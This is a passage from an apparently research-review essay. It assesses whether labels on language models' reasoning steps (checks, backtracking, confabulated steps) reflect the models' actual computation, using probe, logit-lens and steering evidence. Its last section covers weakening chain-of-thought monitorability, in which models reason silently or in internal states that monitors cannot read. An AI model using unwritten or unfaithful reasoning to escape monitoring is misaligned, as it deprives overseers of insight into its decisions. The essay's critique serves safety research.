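The activation-based labels need validating too. The rule for a confabulated step requires a mismatch and a nearly constant probability, but it doesn't require the model to have settled on an answer. It therefore also covers the reverse case, in which the text contains the answer but the logit lens doesn't yet detect it. This can easily happen with multiple-choice questions, because a trace that restates the options contains the correct one from the start. The reverse case may be common, because an estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from traces that didn't count as premature convergence. If a model had settled early and then written several more steps before stating its answer, its trace should have counted.

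In a subset of 1,704 confabulated steps, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85, so some of these steps do follow an early commitment. But the subset is less than 2% of the total. The researchers also emphasize that the model's answer never changed during these steps, but that nearly follows from the definition, which limits the change in probability to 0.02.

Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the logit lens may detect that a model is about to write the answer rather than that it has computed the solution. In one of the paper's printed examples of hidden reasoning, a model uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that a product is at least 16, then writes that the minimum value is therefore 16. The answer's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the second sentence, although the reasoning is written out in the first.

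Three people sorted another 100 cases. They saw both the text and a summary of the probabilities, and the paper doesn't report how often their sorting matched the program's.

The best evidence for the confabulated category comes from an experiment that replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing a different step in the same trace lowered it by about 2 points. Confabulated steps therefore seem to contribute less on average, though replacing them lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on one logic benchmark.

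Boppana and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because all their methods use the same partial trace to predict which option the model will choose. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the beginning, as did interrupting the model and forcing it to answer. A judge reading the text could predict the answer only later in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1. A label on the text is probably a better guide to the computation when the model needs the text to solve the problem.

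### Expressed function or internal process

Researchers can avoid the problem by limiting their claims to the text. Jeong and colleagues describe their labels as approximate and as applying to "textually expressed reasoning functions", not hidden cognitive states. The judge prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter. It counts a step as reflection only if the step explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, as in "Let me reconsider", and it excludes steps that mainly calculate. Human readers are the right standard for such labels, but findings based on them must also be about the text, for example that a training method leads a model to write fewer checks.

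Other researchers treat labels as evidence of what the model is doing. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that labeling traces with Schoenfeld's categories uncovers a model's "dynamic metacognitive regulation", or how it monitors and directs its own thinking. A study can move from the first position to the second without new evidence. Jeong and colleagues used probes to detect the labeled operations in activations, and conclude from this that models maintain a "faithful" correspondence between reasoning text and internal geometry.

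A model presumably has to represent what kind of sentence it is writing in order to write it, so a probe could recognize a check even if the check had no effect on the answer. This fits a result from Jeong and colleagues, whose probes worked almost as well on steps with factual errors (AUROC 0.955) as on steps without them (0.971). The activations reflect the kind of step even when the model carries it out wrongly.

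Boppana and colleagues offer more direct evidence that backtracking can express real uncertainty. A judge marked steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout, and the judge marked 2.0% of steps. In the other traces, where the probe's confidence fell below 90% at some point, the judge marked 4.5%, as one would expect if these steps tend to express real uncertainty.

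The rates don't support the abstract's stronger claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. If the two groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the marked steps came from traces in which the model was confident throughout. Hard questions could also produce both more doubt and more backtracking, even if the backtracking does nothing to resolve the doubt. The researchers looked for shifts in the probe's prediction within ten steps of a marked step and found no consistent pattern across models and datasets.

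### Testing whether a check can change the answer

Before claiming that steps labeled as checking really check something, a researcher needs to know whether the answer was still undecided and whether the step could have changed it.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model first proposes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on math problems and used a language model to find every candidate answer. More than 90% of the stretches of text between consecutive candidates left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

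This is good evidence that much of the later text is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the checks are fake, because a real check would also leave a correct answer unchanged. The share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects would be more informative.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, intervene on single steps. They change the numbers in a step slightly, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text altered too. The second version is a good test of a check, because a working check should bring the model back to the right answer when the earlier steps contain errors. The final score is the average size of the two changes. (If a step has no numbers, they remove it instead.)

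On one set of math problems, about 35% of steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect, with scores of 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were written as checks. In one trace, altering a check of a trigonometric identity changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth of a percentage point. The researchers classified the low-scoring steps with keyword rules, which labeled most of them as calculations. They don't report what share of all checks scored low, so the result doesn't show that checks are more likely than other steps to have almost no effect.

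A step can also score low when its label correctly describes the model's computation. If several steps support the same answer, changing one may have little effect, and forcing an immediate answer prevents the model from following up on a check that failed.

Their steering experiment avoids some of these problems. They found cases in which a trace contained a correct check but the model followed earlier errors and answered wrongly. Adding a steering vector to the activations at the check made the model answer correctly in up to 51% of these cases. Steering didn't change the check's text, so any judge would have given it the same label whether or not the model used the check.

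Written checks can also have a large effect on a model's answers, for better or worse. In the performative reasoning study, the researchers appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and let the model continue. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 40 logic problems from 27.5% to 77.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on another logic benchmark from 87.5% to 65%.

Even if removing a step changes the answer, the step may not work as its text suggests. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that reading a trace can mislead even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would use an external tool before the model had written any reasoning. When steering reversed the decision, the model often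 wrote a justification for the new choice. A judge would probably label that justification as weighing options.

Removing a step tests how much it matters, as does the resampling that Bogdan and colleagues use for importance scores. To test whether the label describes what the step does, a researcher should also predict an effect specific to the category. For checking, one could plant errors in 400 traces and let the model continue from a step labeled as a check in half of them and from another kind of step at a similar point in the rest. If the model corrected the error in 120 of the 200 traces with a check and 40 of the 200 without one, that would be good evidence that the label identifies steps that find errors. If it corrected about 80 in each group, the label would probably describe only how the steps are worded.

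Researchers should state the prediction in advance and then repeat the test on models they didn't use to develop the categories. The performative reasoning study shows why. The researchers there expected hidden-reasoning steps to mark computation that the model still needed, so that cutting the trace at those steps would hurt accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher when they cut there than when they cut a step or two away. They dropped that interpretation but kept the category's name.

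### Categories borrowed from people thinking aloud

A category may seem better established if it comes from research on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe Schoenfeld's theory, which is based on recordings of students thinking aloud, as rigorously validated. They say it attributes expert performance more to how well solvers plan, monitor and evaluate their work than to what they know.

That evidence is about people, and a student's speech only partly reports thinking that would mostly go on without it. A model's text becomes part of its input, so the written steps may affect its later computation more than speaking affects a student's thinking. But a model also learned to write from human text, and can write "Hold on" because people often do at that point in a solution. Boppana and colleagues point out that training that mainly rewards correct answers does little to make a model report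 early on that it has already settled on one.

Schoenfeld's episodes are phases of a solution, but Li, Zhang and colleagues use them to label single sentences. Schoenfeld also chose problems that were not routine for the students, whereas the SAT questions are only moderately difficult and may be routine for DeepSeek-R1.

Li, Zhang and colleagues see the order of the labels as strongly aligned with human behavior. For example, planning is often followed by implementing. They don't compare this order with the order in human transcripts. A worked solution in a textbook would probably show much the same order, but readers wouldn't take it as a record of how its author solved the problem.

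The theory's claim about expertise would be more useful to test. If the claim holds for models, then on problems where a model knows the necessary facts, the model should succeed more often when it plans and monitors its work, and removing those steps should lower its accuracy. If the claim doesn't hold, the categories may still be a convenient way to describe traces, but the research on humans gives no reason to treat them as more than that.

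### Reasoning that leaves no text to label

Step labels cover only what a model writes, and models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved math problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

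Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also help. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, study newer models that replace written steps with a small number of internal states. Researchers can try to translate those states into text, but a judge would then be labeling the translation.

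A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't necessarily do so every time it writes a trace. The evidence on model size is mixed. Boppana and colleagues found that on recall questions, the final answer was detectable earlier in larger DeepSeek models, so more of their text came after the answer was settled. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps on math problems. The tasks may explain the difference, because a larger model is more likely to know a fact from the start but may still need to work through a calculation.

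Comparisons between generations of models are the most vulnerable to this problem. Suppose an older model writes 12 checks per problem and a newer one writes 4, and the judge labels every step correctly. The newer model may check less, or it may do more of its checking without writing it out, and a researcher can't tell which from the labels. Planting errors would help here too, because the researcher can count how many each model corrects, whether or not it writes a check.
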